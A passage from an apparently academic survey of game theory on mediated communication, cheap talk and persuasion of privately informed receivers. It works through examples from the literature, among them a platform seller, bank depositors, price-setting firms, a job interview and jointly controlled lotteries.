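With ten actions, the receiver has ten billion plans for each possible report. The linear program still stays small because the receiver can choose its best action separately for each recommendation. One extra variable for each best payoff replaces the list of plans.

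### One buyer with private tastes

The platform example shows how much a double deviation can matter. Suppose a single buyer replaces the three buyers and privately knows their own type, which is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The product suits type 0 in state 0 and type 1 in state 1. At a price of 1/3, the buyer gains 2/3 from a product that suits them and loses 1/3 from one that doesn't. State 1 has a prior probability of 1/6. The seller gets 3 from a sale, which keeps the numbers comparable with the three-buyer case.

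After the best public message from the original example, the buyer assigns probability 0, 1/3 or 1 to state 1. Type 0 buys at 0 and 1/3, and type 1 buys at 1/3 and 1. The table compares these purchases with those under silence and with the best a mediator could do if it knew the buyer's type.

| Arrangement | Type 0 buys in state 0 | Type 0 buys in state 1 | Type 1 buys in state 0 | Type 1 buys in state 1 | Seller's payoff in each state |
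|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best public message | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Mediator who knows the buyer's type | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 |

The seller's payoff in a state is type 1's purchase probability plus twice type 0's. For the seller to report the state honestly, this payoff must again be the same in both states.

The last row shows the most that obedience allows. Type 1 follows a recommendation to buy only if the mediator makes it in state 0 at most 0.4 times as often as in state 1. The seller therefore gets at most 2 + 0.4 in state 0. To bring the payoff in state 1 down to the same level, the mediator tells type 0 not to buy in three out of ten cases.

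This device fails if the mediator has to ask for the buyer's type. An honest buyer of type 1 expects exactly zero, because its gains in state 1 cancel its losses in state 0. If it claims to be type 0, it hears "don't buy" only in state 1, when it wants the product, so it buys. When it hears "buy", state 1 has a probability of only about 0.12, so it doesn't buy. This deviation gives it an expected payoff of 1/6 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 1/30. Type 1 has to both lie and disobey to gain. If it lied and then obeyed, it would lose an expected 0.2, and after an honest report it can't do better than obey.

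No other device gets the seller above 2.25 once the mediator has to ask. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that type 0 buys in states 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the same probabilities for type 1. Type 1 must not gain by claiming to be type 0 and doing the opposite of what it hears. Multiplied by 18, this condition is

2b₁ − 5b₀ ≥ 2(1 − a₁) − 5(1 − a₀).

Let R be the seller's payoff, so that R = 2a₀ + b₀ = 2a₁ + b₁. Substituting for b₀ and b₁ and rearranging gives

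3R ≤ 3 + 5a₀ − 2a₁.

Since a₀ ≤ 1, the right side is at most 8 − 2a₁. Since b₁ ≤ 1, we also have 2a₁ ≥ R − 1. So 3R ≤ 9 − R, which gives R ≤ 9/4. The public message already achieves 9/4, so the mediator gains nothing by questioning the buyer.

Knowing the buyer's type helps the mediator only because the mediator has to keep the seller honest. A designer who could see the state would get the seller 2.5 with a public message, and knowing the buyer's type as well would not raise that. A mediator who can't see the state has to keep the seller honest by sometimes discouraging type 0 from buying. The news that discourages type 0 is good news for type 1, and if the mediator can't hide it from type 1, type 1 will refuse some of the less favourable recommendations it would otherwise have followed.

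### When asking the receiver adds nothing

A large class of problems has the same feature. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways a designer who knows the state can inform a receiver with a private type. The designer can ask for the receiver's type and tailor the message to the answer, or show every type the result of the same experiment.

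In their basic model the state ω lies between 0 and 1. The receiver either acts, which gives it ω − r, or doesn't, which gives it 0. Its private type r, also between 0 and 1, is the cost of acting and is independent of the state. Let U(r) be the expected payoff of type r. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a designer can bring about a payoff function U if and only if it is convex and lies between two bounds:

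max{E[ω] − r, 0} ≤ U(r) ≤ E[max{ω − r, 0}].

The lower bound is the receiver's payoff with no information, and the upper bound is its payoff when it knows the state. For each such function, there is a single experiment that produces it.

These conditions are necessary. If the receiver makes a given report and obeys, it acts with some probability Q, and its payoff is a constant minus Q times its true cost r. The payoff from each report is therefore a straight line in r. The receiver chooses the report with the highest payoff at its own r, so its payoff as a function of r is the maximum of these lines, which is convex. The lower bound holds because the receiver can ignore the designer, and the upper bound holds because no information is more useful to it than the truth.

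To get from a convex U back to an experiment, they use its slope, which at r is minus the probability that type r acts. Adding one to the slope gives a cumulative distribution, which can serve as the distribution of the receiver's estimate of ω. By a theorem of David Blackwell's, some experiment produces that distribution exactly when U respects the bounds. Under this experiment, each type r acts when its estimate exceeds its cost, and gets U(r). U also determines how often each type acts, and therefore the payoff of a designer who cares about the action and the receiver's welfare, so such a designer gains nothing by tailoring the message to the receiver's report.

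Suppose, for example, ω is uniform and the designer offers a choice of two tests, one showing whether ω is above 1/3 and the other whether it is above 2/3. Types below 1/2 choose the first test and types above 1/2 choose the second. If the designer publishes both results instead, nobody behaves differently. A receiver with a cost of 0.4 would have chosen the first test, and it now also learns whether ω is in the middle third or the top third. The average state in the middle third is 1/2, so it acts in either case, as before.

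Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that controls the press. Each outlet endorses the government if the state is above the outlet's own standard, and readers differ in how much persuading they need to support the government. If the density of reader types is log-concave (its logarithm is concave, as with the normal and uniform distributions), the government does best to ban every outlet whose standard exceeds some threshold. Readers then learn the exact state if it is below the threshold, but otherwise learn only that it is above. Because of the equivalence, the government would gain nothing by restricting each reader to one outlet of their choice.

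With only two states, the equivalence is stronger. For any device that keeps the receiver honest and obedient, there is an experiment under which every type acts with the same probability in each state as under the device. This explains the platform example. The two buyer types there have opposite tastes, but relabelling "not buying" as the action for type 0 means that both types act when state 1 is likely enough. The relabelling also turns type 1's double deviation into an ordinary lie. Since the matching experiment leaves purchases in each state unchanged, it also leaves the seller's incentive to report honestly unchanged. The equivalence therefore holds even if the mediator has to ask the seller for the state.

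The receiver's type can also be information about the state, as in an example from Bergemann and Morris. A bank is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. A depositor who leaves its money in gets 0.9 if the bank is solvent and −1 if it isn't, and one who withdraws gets 0. The regulator knows the bank's condition and wants as few withdrawals as possible. The depositor has a private signal of the bank's condition that is right 70 percent of the time. Without the regulator, the depositor withdraws whenever its signal is bad, which happens half the time.

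A regulator who knew each depositor's private signal would tell an optimistic depositor nothing, because that depositor stays anyway. It would give a pessimistic depositor a favourable report whenever the bank was solvent and in about 39 percent of the cases where it wasn't, which is just enough to make staying worthwhile. The share of depositors who withdraw would fall to 21.5 percent. But if the regulator has to ask, an optimistic depositor will claim to be pessimistic to get the warnings, and the lie alone is enough to benefit them. Bergemann and Morris report that anything the regulator can achieve by asking, it can also achieve with a public signal. The best public signal gives everyone the pessimist's report, and 31 percent of depositors withdraw.

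Other work reaches similar conclusions in richer settings. Guo and Shmaya, in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a receiver with private information about the quality of a project. Under the sender's best policy, each type of receiver accepts the project if its quality falls within a range. These ranges are nested, with wider ranges for more optimistic types. This policy remains optimal even if the sender can tailor disclosure to the receiver's reported type. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, adds a cost of paying attention, which the receiver also knows privately. A single signal can still reproduce the actions and effort that any menu of signals would induce.

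### Where the equivalence fails

The basic equivalence needs two actions and a payoff that is linear in the state, or in some transformation of it. Kolotilin and colleagues show in the paper's supplement that the equivalence generally fails if either assumption is dropped.

With more than two actions, a piece of information that doesn't affect one choice may affect another. Suppose an investor can buy zero, one or two units of an asset whose return ω is uniform between 0 and 1. Three types of investor have different costs:

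| Investor | Cost of the first unit | Cost of the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The designer offers a choice of two reports. The first shows whether ω is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.6, or above 0.6, which is all that investor A needs to know. The second uses the thresholds 0.4 and 0.8, which give investor B all the information it needs. Investor C is indifferent between the two. Each report has one threshold close to C's own and one further away, so with either report C's expected payoff is 0.0125 lower than if it knew ω.

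No single experiment can produce these payoffs, because it would have to reveal all four thresholds to serve A and B perfectly. C would then combine the 0.2 threshold from one report with the 0.8 threshold from the other, and its shortfall would be only 0.0025. Asking each investor to choose one report prevents C from combining them. The supplement also gives an example in which offering this choice raises the payoff of a designer who cares only about how often the receiver takes the highest action.

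Candogan and Strack (2023), in *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents*, find that when payoffs are linear in the state, some optimal mechanism has a simple form. For each combination of reported types, it divides the states into groups and makes the same recommendation for every state in a group. The ranges spanned by any two groups are either nested or disjoint.

The other failure can occur only when there are at least three states. In the example below, the states are equally likely, and the table gives each type's payoff from acting.

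| Receiver's type | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| Willing | −1.5 | −1 | 2 |

Under one test, the recommendation is to act always in state 3 and half the time in state 2. Under another, it is to act always in state 3 and a quarter of the time in state 1. The reluctant type expects a payoff of zero from either test, so it accepts the first. The willing type prefers the second because state 1 is only slightly worse for it than state 2. As a result, the reluctant type acts half the time, more often than the willing type, which acts only five-twelfths of the time.

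A public experiment could never make the willing type act less often than the reluctant type, since any message that persuades the reluctant type also persuades the willing one. A menu of tests would therefore help a sender who prefers that the reluctant type act and the willing type not act.

### Mediation that helps both sides

In the investor example, the point of asking was to keep one type of receiver less well informed. But Corrao and Dai identify a class of games, called acceptance games, in which a mediator chosen for the sender's benefit also leaves the receiver better off. In these games, the receiver accepts or rejects a risky proposal and privately knows the value of its outside option. The sender's payoff is the probability that the receiver accepts, whatever the state, so the sender has transparent motives.

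In one example of this class, an innovator offers a firm a bundle of projects. If the firm accepts, it chooses how much effort to put into each one. Effort is the probability that the project succeeds, and it costs the firm half the square of that probability. The firm therefore sets its effort on each project equal to the project's expected payoff, so the bundle is worth half the sum of the squares of those expected payoffs. Uncertainty lowers this value because the firm spreads its effort over projects that turn out to be useless.

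Suppose there are three projects and three equally likely states. Project A pays 0.75 in the first state, B pays 1 in the second and C pays 1 in the third. Each pays nothing in the other states. If the firm's outside option is uniform between 0 and 1/2, the acceptance probability is the sum of the squared expected payoffs. This is 0.5625 if the firm is certain of A, 1 if it is certain of B or C, and about 0.28 if it knows nothing.

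Direct talk can give the innovator at most 0.5625. Every message would have to lead to the same acceptance probability, and for that probability to be higher, the firm would have to assign A a probability below 0.28 after every message. Those beliefs can't average to the prior of 1/3.

A mediator can do better with the following device, which treats a report of C in the same way as a report of B:

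| Message | Firm's belief | Probability after report "A" | Probability after report "B" | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | A for certain | 13/18 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| "Probably B" | A 1/5, B 4/5 | 5/36 | 5/9 | 0.6625 |
| "Probably C" | A 1/5, C 4/5 | 5/36 | 0 | 0.6625 |
| "B or C" | B 1/2, C 1/2 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.5 |

Every report gives the innovator an acceptance probability of 85/144, or about 0.590. The message "B or C" stops the innovator from always claiming to have one of the better projects, because it leaves the firm unsure where to put its effort.

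The mediator also raises the firm's expected payoff, from at most 0.329 under direct talk to 0.338. This payoff is 1/4 plus a quarter of the squared acceptance probability. It is increasing and convex in that probability, so the firm benefits when the average probability rises and also when the probability varies, which it never does in a cheap-talk equilibrium.

Corrao and Dai prove that the firm's payoff has this convex form whenever the distribution of outside options is log-concave. Any mediator who raises the innovator's payoff above the best that talk can achieve then also makes the firm better off on average. Such a mediator exists at some priors if each state has exactly one paying project and the worst state isn't just a lower-paying version of another. If A and B were the same project with different payoffs, a firm that was nearly sure of A would only gain from a chance of B, and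 the argument would fail.

### When every informed player also acts

In the games so far, only one side acts. Competing firms that share information through a trade association or pricing software each have private information and set their own prices. Each can lie to the mediator and then adjust its price to suit the lie. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) ask when a mediator can change anything in such games.

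They study n identical players with independent private types and quadratic payoffs. A player of type θ who expects the others' actions to total A has the best response α + φθ + ρA. Because ρ is positive, each player wants to do more when they expect the others to do more. Without communication, the game has a unique equilibrium. Communication is informative if it leads to any other outcome.

The quadratic form makes the double deviations manageable. A player of type θ who reports θ′ will change every recommendation by the same amount, φ(θ − θ′). Apart from a term that the report doesn't affect, its expected payoff is then

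V(θ, Ā(θ′)) + σ²(θ′)/2.

Here Ā(θ′) is the total action the player can expect from the others after reporting θ′, and V, the player's payoff from responding optimally to that expected total, measures what the player gains by manipulating the others. The second part, half the variance of the recommendations that follow the report, is the value of learning about the others' actions. This value is the same for every true type, so the mediator can use information like money, to compensate players for reports that make the others behave less favourably.

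Now take two types θ and θ′, neither of which gains by imitating the other. Adding their two honesty conditions cancels the information terms and leaves

M (θ − θ′)(Ā(θ) − Ā(θ′)) ≥ 0,

where M = ∂²V/∂θ∂A measures how much more a higher type gains when the others raise their actions. If M is negative, higher reports can never lead to higher actions by the others.

This rules out informative communication between price-setting firms with private costs. Suppose a firm's sales are D − a/2 + rA, where a is its own price and A the sum of its rivals' prices. A firm with a higher cost charges more, but it gains less when rivals raise their prices, because it earns a smaller margin on each customer they lose to it. M is −r/2, so honesty requires that a higher reported cost never lead to higher prices from rivals. But under obedience, rivals who learn that a firm's cost is high expect it to charge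 more, and they raise their own prices in response. Both requirements can hold only if the rivals' average price doesn't depend on the report, and Dai and Merotto show that the outcome is then the same as under silence, for every distribution of costs. Letting the mediator pay or charge firms according to their reports wouldn't help, because such payments would cancel in the same way as the information terms.

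If firms privately know their demand instead, a firm with higher demand both charges more and gains more from higher rival prices. M is then r, and the conflict disappears. A firm with weak demand may still want to exaggerate it so that its rivals charge more, and the mediator can offer only information in return. Assuming that demand is high enough to keep prices at or above cost, Dai and Merotto prove that informative communication is possible if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. With two firms, r = 1/4 and no production costs, the lowest possible demand must be less than a fifth of the average.

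Demand uniform between 0 and 1 meets this condition, and a simple device works. The mediator asks each firm whether its demand is below a cutoff of about 0.12, and makes an announcement only if both say yes. A firm that says yes therefore learns whether its rival's demand is also below the cutoff. If it is, the rival will charge about 0.08 on average, and if not, about 0.73. Across both cases, the rival's price averages 0.650. A firm that says no learns nothing, but its rival's price averages 0.669. A firm with demand at the cutoff is indifferent between the two answers. Firms with lower demand say yes because they prefer the information, and firms with higher demand say no because they prefer the higher rival price.

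Every type of firm earns more than it would under silence, where the average price is 0.667. Firms with the weakest demand gain about 5 percent, and a firm with average demand gains about 0.2 percent. Dai and Merotto show that no communication equilibrium in these games makes any type worse off than silence. In equilibrium, reporting honestly must be at least as good for a player as drawing its report at random from the prior. A player who reported at random would face the same average behaviour from the others as under silence, possibly with some information as well.

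The conditions are harder to meet, and can fail, when demand is higher for all firms, production costs are lower, there are more firms, or their prices are more strongly linked. Each of these changes increases what firms gain from pushing up their rivals' prices, relative to the value of the mediator's information. When sharing information could raise total profits, a mediator who must rely on firms' unverified reports always achieves less of that gain than one who can verify them.

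Mediation can still succeed in these markets where open announcements fail. If the firms announced their demand to one another simultaneously, and prices were above cost, the announcements would be uninformative. Each firm would hear its rivals' messages whatever it said, so admitting to weak demand would lead rivals to lower their prices without giving the firm any more information.

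## When conversation can replace the mediator

In an open conversation, each player hears everything the other says, so to do without a mediator, the players have to replace both its lottery and its secrecy. They can run a fair lottery themselves, and if they talk for long enough, they can use it to reach outcomes that no single message can produce. They generally need outside help for secrecy, but the helper can finish before the conversation starts and never has to learn the sender's type.

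### Tossing a coin by talking

In the earlier example, the players each named a number from 1 to 9 to decide whether their conversation would continue. This is a jointly controlled lottery, whose odds neither player can change alone. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns described the procedure in 1968. In its simplest form, a joint coin toss, each player says "one" or "two" at the same moment, and matching numbers count as heads.

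A coin toss that both players see can't replace the mediator's hidden lottery in the Forges game. If the players tossed the coin first, type L would know the result when it spoke and would choose the better message. If they tossed it after the report, the receiver would already know the report and could ignore the coin. Forges notes that when the sender speaks only once, joint lotteries add nothing that the receiver couldn't achieve by randomising.

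The coin becomes useful when it is tossed between two messages. The sender then chooses its first message expecting an average of what follows heads and what follows tails, and this average can make it indifferent between messages it would otherwise rank. In the uniform-quadratic game with a bias of at most 1/8, two rounds of talk match the best mediator in this way. In a 1984 example by Forges with finitely many types and actions, two messages with a coin toss between them give every sender type a higher payoff than any single-message equilibrium does. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that extra rounds can't raise the best payoff of a sender with transparent motives, although they can raise the receiver's.

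### What any conversation can reach

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, characterised the equilibrium payoffs that two players can reach by talking for as long as they like, when one of them is better informed than the other. For a sender-receiver game, their result amounts to the following rules:

1. For every belief the receiver might hold, list the payoffs that would result if the talk stopped there and the receiver took a best response.
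2. When the sender speaks, the receiver's belief can move, as long as the new beliefs average to the old one. Each sender type must expect the same payoff after every message.
3. When the players toss a joint coin, the belief stays where it is. The expected payoffs can move, as long as they average to the old ones.
4. A combination of prior and payoffs is an equilibrium of some conversation if and only if a sequence of these moves leads from it to the list in step 1.

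Step 2 has one exception. A type may expect a lower payoff from a message it never sends than from the messages it does send, but not a higher one.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Aumann and Hart call the process here a dimartingale because at each step either the belief or the sender's payoffs must stay constant. Hart had found the same structure in repeated games in 1985.

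A finite list of linear inequalities is enough to describe the outcomes a mediator can produce, whereas these sequences have no limit on their length. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, point out that the characterisation based on these sequences is too abstract to yield an algorithm for deciding whether a mediator would improve on talk. The characterisation also allows conversations that never end, although Forges knows of no game that needs one.

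### A job interview without a deadline

In *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, Forges (1990) used the hiring game from the discussion of information design to show that some payoffs require at least two rounds of signalling, and that others require a conversation with no deadline. The employer's best decision is job 1 when the probability it assigns to type H is below 1/5, and changes to job 2 at 1/5, no job at 2/5, job 3 at 3/5 and job 4 at 4/5. Type H gets 3 from job 1, 4 from job 2, 0 from no job, 10 from job 3 and 6 from job 4, while type L gets 6, 10, 0, 4 and 3 from the same decisions.

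Suppose both types are equally likely, so the employer hires nobody if the candidate says nothing. A candidate of either type gets 6 by revealing their type.

A longer conversation can do better. Type L first admits its type with probability 2/3 and takes job 1. Otherwise it says "perhaps H", as type H always does. After "perhaps H", the employer's belief in H is 3/4, and the employer and candidate toss a joint coin. On heads, the employer offers job 3. On tails, the candidate speaks again. Type H now admits its type with probability 8/9 and takes job 4. Otherwise it says "perhaps L", as type L always does, and the belief falls to 1/4. They toss another coin. On heads, the employer offers job 2. On tails, type L admits its type with probability 8/9. Otherwise the belief returns to 3/4, and they repeat the process from the first coin toss.

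Just before a coin toss at belief 3/4, type H expects 8 and type L expects 6. Heads gives L 4 from job 3, and tails leads to a stage where L expects 8, so its average is 6. L would also get 6 by admitting its type at the start, so it is willing to randomise. H gets 10 from heads and 6 from tails, an average of 8, and would get only 3 by claiming to be L. At belief 1/4, the same calculation applies with the types exchanged, so H expects 6 and L expects 8.

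The conversation therefore gives type H 8 and type L 6. A mirror-image version, in which type H makes the first admission, gives type H 6 and type L 8. If the players first toss a coin to choose between the two versions, each type expects 7.

A deadline would destroy this equilibrium. Suppose the candidate can speak only once more after a coin toss at belief 3/4. That final message can at best reveal the type, which gives type L 6. Before the toss, type L would expect an average of 4 and 6, which is less than the 6 it could have had by admitting its type earlier, so it would not have said "perhaps H". The same reasoning rules out the round before that, and so on back to the start. With any fixed deadline, neither type can get more than 6 at this prior. Without a deadline, the conversation is still usually short, because the probability that it continues after each toss and any message that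 follows is only 1/6.

The candidate gains from the long conversation at the employer's expense. The employer expects a payoff of only 9.1 from it, compared with 10 if the candidate reveals its type immediately. Forges reports that Robert Simon later modified the example so that, before the candidate learns its type, both players prefer the best long conversation to every conversation with a deadline.

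A mediator can give each type 8.8. No conversation can match this, because 8.8 is the highest average payoff the candidate can get at any belief, reached only with job 2 at belief 1/5 or job 3 at belief 4/5. A conversation that matched the mediator would always have to end at one of those two points. At any moment before the end, the belief and the candidate's payoffs would both be averages of their values at the two points, with the same weights. A message that changed the belief would therefore change the payoffs, which step 2 rules out.

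### Private signals before the talk

Although a mediator can do more than plain conversation in the hiring game, Forges found that the equilibrium payoffs with a mediator are exactly the correlated equilibrium payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, as in Myerson's example of two players choosing x or y, the players act on related private signals received before the game starts. In a game that begins with talk, the sender's signal can specify which message to send for each type, and the receiver's signal can specify how to respond to each message. The signals are independent of the sender's type, and the sender reports nothing to whoever issues them.

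Forges uses an example from Salamanca Lugo to show how such signals work. In it, the sender's payoff depends only on the action, and the prior probability of type H is 2/5.

| Receiver's action | If the sender is type H | If the sender is type L |
|---|---|---|
| j1 | 2, 0 | 2, 5 |
| j2 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| j3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |
| j4 | 1, 5 | 1, 0 |

In the silent game, the receiver plays j2 and the sender gets 0. The sender can get 2 by direct talk, 2.5 with a mediator and 2.8 by persuasion. After the report "H", the best mediator recommends j3 with probability 3/4 and j4 with probability 1/4. After "L", it recommends j1 or j3 with equal probability.

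To produce the same outcome without reporting to a mediator, the players need two messages, "left" and "right", and a pair of private instructions drawn with these probabilities:

| Instruction to the sender | Receiver told to answer "left" with j1 and "right" with j3 | Receiver told to answer "left" with j1 and "right" with j4 |
|---|---|---|
| Say "right" if H, "left" if L | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Say "right" whatever the type | 1/2 | 0 |

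A sender with the first instruction knows that "right" is equally likely to lead to j3 or j4. It expects 2 from "right" and gets 2 from "left", so it is willing to do as instructed. A sender with the second instruction knows that "right" leads to j3, its favourite action. A receiver told to use j4 can infer that the sender is separating the types, so it learns from "right" that the type is H, which makes j4 optimal. A receiver told to use j3 thinks the sender may be saying "right" whatever its type, so after hearing "right" it puts probability 1/2 on H and is willing to play j3.

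The sender sometimes has to speak without knowing what its message will mean to the receiver, as it does when it reports to a mediator. But in plain talk, the players have no such uncertainty about earlier messages, because both have heard the whole conversation.

Vida and Forges describe a version that works for sender-receiver games generally. Before the talk, a device draws a recommended action for each possible type, using the mediator's probabilities. It gives the sender a list with an entry for each type, containing a code name for the type, the recommended action in cipher, and a password that authenticates the entry. It gives the receiver the key to the cipher and a way to check the passwords. The sender then transmits the entry for its type without knowing which action it contains. The receiver can't tell which type the code name stands for.

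Choosing another type's entry has the same effect as lying to the mediator, so a sender who would report truthfully to the mediator has no reason to do it. If the sender alters an entry, the password will almost certainly be wrong, and the receiver then draws an action as if some arbitrary type had reported. Forges proved in 1985 that a single message with such signals can reproduce every communication equilibrium payoff of a finite sender-receiver game, so further rounds of messages add no new payoffs. Andreas Blume later showed that the optimal device for the uniform-quadratic game can also be replaced in this way.

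The players still need a third party to issue the signals. Unlike the original mediator, this one can finish its work before the sender learns anything, and it never learns the sender's information. Vida and Forges also list ways for two players to do without a third party. The players can use cryptography if neither has enough computing power to break the code, or urns or sealed envelopes if they can meet.

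### When both players have something to hide

The scheme is harder to carry out if both players have private information and both act. A player who learns what they need first can stop cooperating, and by then it may be too late to punish them.

Vida and Forges illustrate this with two players who each hold a secret bit, 0 or 1. The right action for both is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If both choose correctly, each gets 3, and if both are wrong, each gets nothing. If only one is right, that player gets 6 and the other loses 2. Each value of a player's bit is assigned one of four codes. The player knows only the code for the bit they hold, while the other player knows the codes for both values. A player who lies about their bit must therefore guess the code, and has a one in four chance of guessing correctly.

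A mediator can collect the bits and codes, tell both players the right action if the codes are valid, and otherwise recommend actions at random. Honest players get 3 each, while a player who lies gets about 2.8 on average. But no conversation with a fixed deadline can achieve this, even if the players receive private signals beforehand. In the last stage where one player still needs information, the other can send a random message instead of the truth. The player who does this still hears the partner's message and so learns the right action, while the partner sometimes does not.

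To deter false messages, the device secretly picks one stage for the real exchange and fills the others with meaningless messages. After each stage, the players compare labels that match only if that stage was the real one. A player who sends a false message will probably do so at a dummy stage. The other player sees that the message's code is invalid, stops the conversation and punishes the cheater before the cheater has learned anything. The conversation has no fixed length, but it ends with probability one.

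With this construction, Vida and Forges show that two players can reproduce any communication equilibrium of a finite game by talking, if they first receive suitable private signals. The equilibrium must give every type of each player strictly more than the other player could hold it to by punishing it under the original beliefs. This excludes little, because every communication equilibrium gives each type at least that much. If each player can impose a sufficiently bad outcome whatever the types are, two stages of talk are enough. In general, sealed envelopes that the players can open later would reduce the number of stages to four.

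### Two actions or three

Many sender-receiver games need neither a mediator nor private signals. Arieli and colleagues prove that if the receiver has only two actions, a mediator can't improve on direct talk for the sender, the receiver or any measure of welfare that increases with both their payoffs.

Suppose the receiver can accept or reject a proposal. Every sender type that wants acceptance will make whichever report leads to it most often, so a device that gives the sender no reason to lie must give all these types the same, highest chance of acceptance. All the types that want rejection must likewise share the lowest chance. The device can therefore distinguish only between these two groups. If the receiver, knowing only the sender's group, would want to do what that group wants in both cases, both players do best when the sender names its preferred action and the receiver takes it,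 which requires no mediator. If the receiver would not want to do what one of the groups wants, no device whose recommendations the receiver would always follow can give the two groups different chances, and the players do as well without communicating as they would with any mediator.

A mediator may still benefit someone outside the game. In another example from Arieli and colleagues, states 0 and 1 are equally likely. The receiver gets 1 for matching its action to the state, 1/2 for playing action 0 in state 1, and 0 for playing action 1 in state 0. The sender has similar preferences, but a third party gains only if the receiver plays action 1 in state 0. That never happens with direct talk, because a sender in state 0 wouldn't send a message that made state 1 seem more likely. A mediator can recommend action 1 always in state 1 and half the time in state 0, and the receiver is just willing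 to comply. The third party then gains a quarter of the time.

With three actions, a mediator can help both players. Arieli and colleagues construct a game with three equally likely states and these payoffs, the sender's first:

| Receiver's action | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Action 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Action 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

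Without communication, each player gets 1/3. A mediator can raise this to 1/2 each by tossing a fair coin to choose between the sender's favourite action in the reported state and the receiver's favourite. The sender can't gain by lying, since one false report also gives it 1/2 and the other gives it nothing. The receiver can't gain by disobeying, because any recommendation leaves two states equally likely, and the recommended action is its favourite in one of them.

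Both players get less than 1/2 in every conversation, however long. Their payoffs must be equal, because the sender can get at least as much as the receiver by imitating another state, and the receiver can get at least as much as the sender by shifting every action one place along the cycle. Since at most one of them can win, neither can get more than 1/2. For both to get exactly 1/2, the conversation would always have to rule out one state and leave the other two equally likely, and the state it ruled out would determine the receiver's action.

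The sender could exploit that by pretending to be in a randomly chosen state and following the conversation until it was about to rule out some state for the first time. With probability 1/3, this would lead to the action the sender wanted, and the sender would continue. Otherwise it could choose messages that kept that state possible, and the receiver would eventually play one of the other two actions, which would be right for the sender half the time. The sender would get 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the supposed equilibrium fails.

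Arieli and colleagues believed this to be the first finite example in which a mediator improves on long talk for both players, but the Forges game is an earlier one, with only two types. In that game, talk of any length gives the sender an average of 3 and the receiver 4, while the best device for the sender can raise these to 4 and 4.5.

### A mediator that only calculates

*One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) shows that a mediator can reproduce any communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers without randomising or sending private messages. Each player sends the mediator one private message, and the mediator then makes a public announcement that depends on the messages by a fixed formula. The randomness comes from the players' own choices, and each player uses its private message to interpret the announcement. Lehrer and Sorin compare this to an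 election, where the votes are secret and the result is public.

The Forges game needs only a simple version. The sender privately submits its type and a number from 0 to 2, and the receiver privately submits a number from 0 to 2. The mediator adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 3. If the reported type is H, the mediator announces j3 when the remainder is 0 or 1, and j2 when it is 2. If the reported type is L, it announces j3 only when the remainder is 0. This is another jointly controlled lottery, and its announcements have the same probabilities as the recommendations of device 3 in the earlier list. The announcement can be public because the sender takes no further action, so the mediator only has to keep the submissions secret.

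### More people in the conversation

Larger groups can provide secrecy without a mediator, since some members can talk without the others hearing. Imre Bárány and Forges showed around 1990 that with four or more players, private conversations can replace a mediator, at least when the game's payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers. Their schemes relied on threats that the players might not want to carry out. Gerardi's *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (2002) removed this weakness for five or more players when every combination of types is possible. In his scheme, three players send the same message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a single liar cannot change the message the fourth player accepts.

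*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) lowered the number of players needed to four. It also showed that when up to k players may cheat together, talk can replace the mediator if there are more than 3k players in total, or more than 4k if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

Arieli and colleagues conclude that a mediator adds nothing, by any measure of welfare, when a receiver has three informed advisers, because the group then has four players. With two advisers, a mediator can still make new outcomes possible, but none that all three players prefer to every equilibrium of direct talk.

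## When the sender chooses the mediator after learning its type

A sender who hires a mediator usually already knows its type. This matters even in the Forges game, where type H prefers device 3 and type L prefers device 2, although both devices are best for the sender on average. If each type proposed the device it preferred, the proposal would reveal the type. The receiver would then ignore the mediator and play j3 against type H and j1 against type L, which gives type L nothing.

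Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, described this dilemma for any "principal", a party that sets the rules under which others act. To conceal its information, an informed principal must choose the same rules whatever it knows, but its information affects which rules it prefers. Koessler and Skreta work out which communication equilibria remain possible when the principal can only choose a mediator, whose recommendations are not binding.

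### An unexpected proposal

The game has four steps:

1. Chance draws the sender's type, and the sender learns it.
2. The sender publicly proposes a device.
3. The receiver sees the proposal and revises its belief about the type.
4. The sender reports to the device in confidence, the device sends the receiver a message, and the receiver acts.

The players cannot communicate outside the device. This assumption is plausible when the sender controls the channel, as a platform or the head of an organisation might.

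In equilibrium, we can assume that all types propose the same device. If they proposed different ones, the sender could instead report its type to a single larger device, which would then run the device that type would have proposed. The outcome would be the same, and the receiver would know no more than before. Myerson calls this the principle of inscrutability. Because all types make the same proposal, the receiver keeps its prior belief after seeing the expected proposal.

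Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after a proposal that no type was supposed to make, so Koessler and Skreta allow any belief about the sender's type. They call a communication equilibrium an informed communication equilibrium if, for every other device the sender might propose, there is some belief and some equilibrium of the ensuing game in which no type gets a higher payoff than in the original equilibrium.

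### Why silence is the only deviation to check

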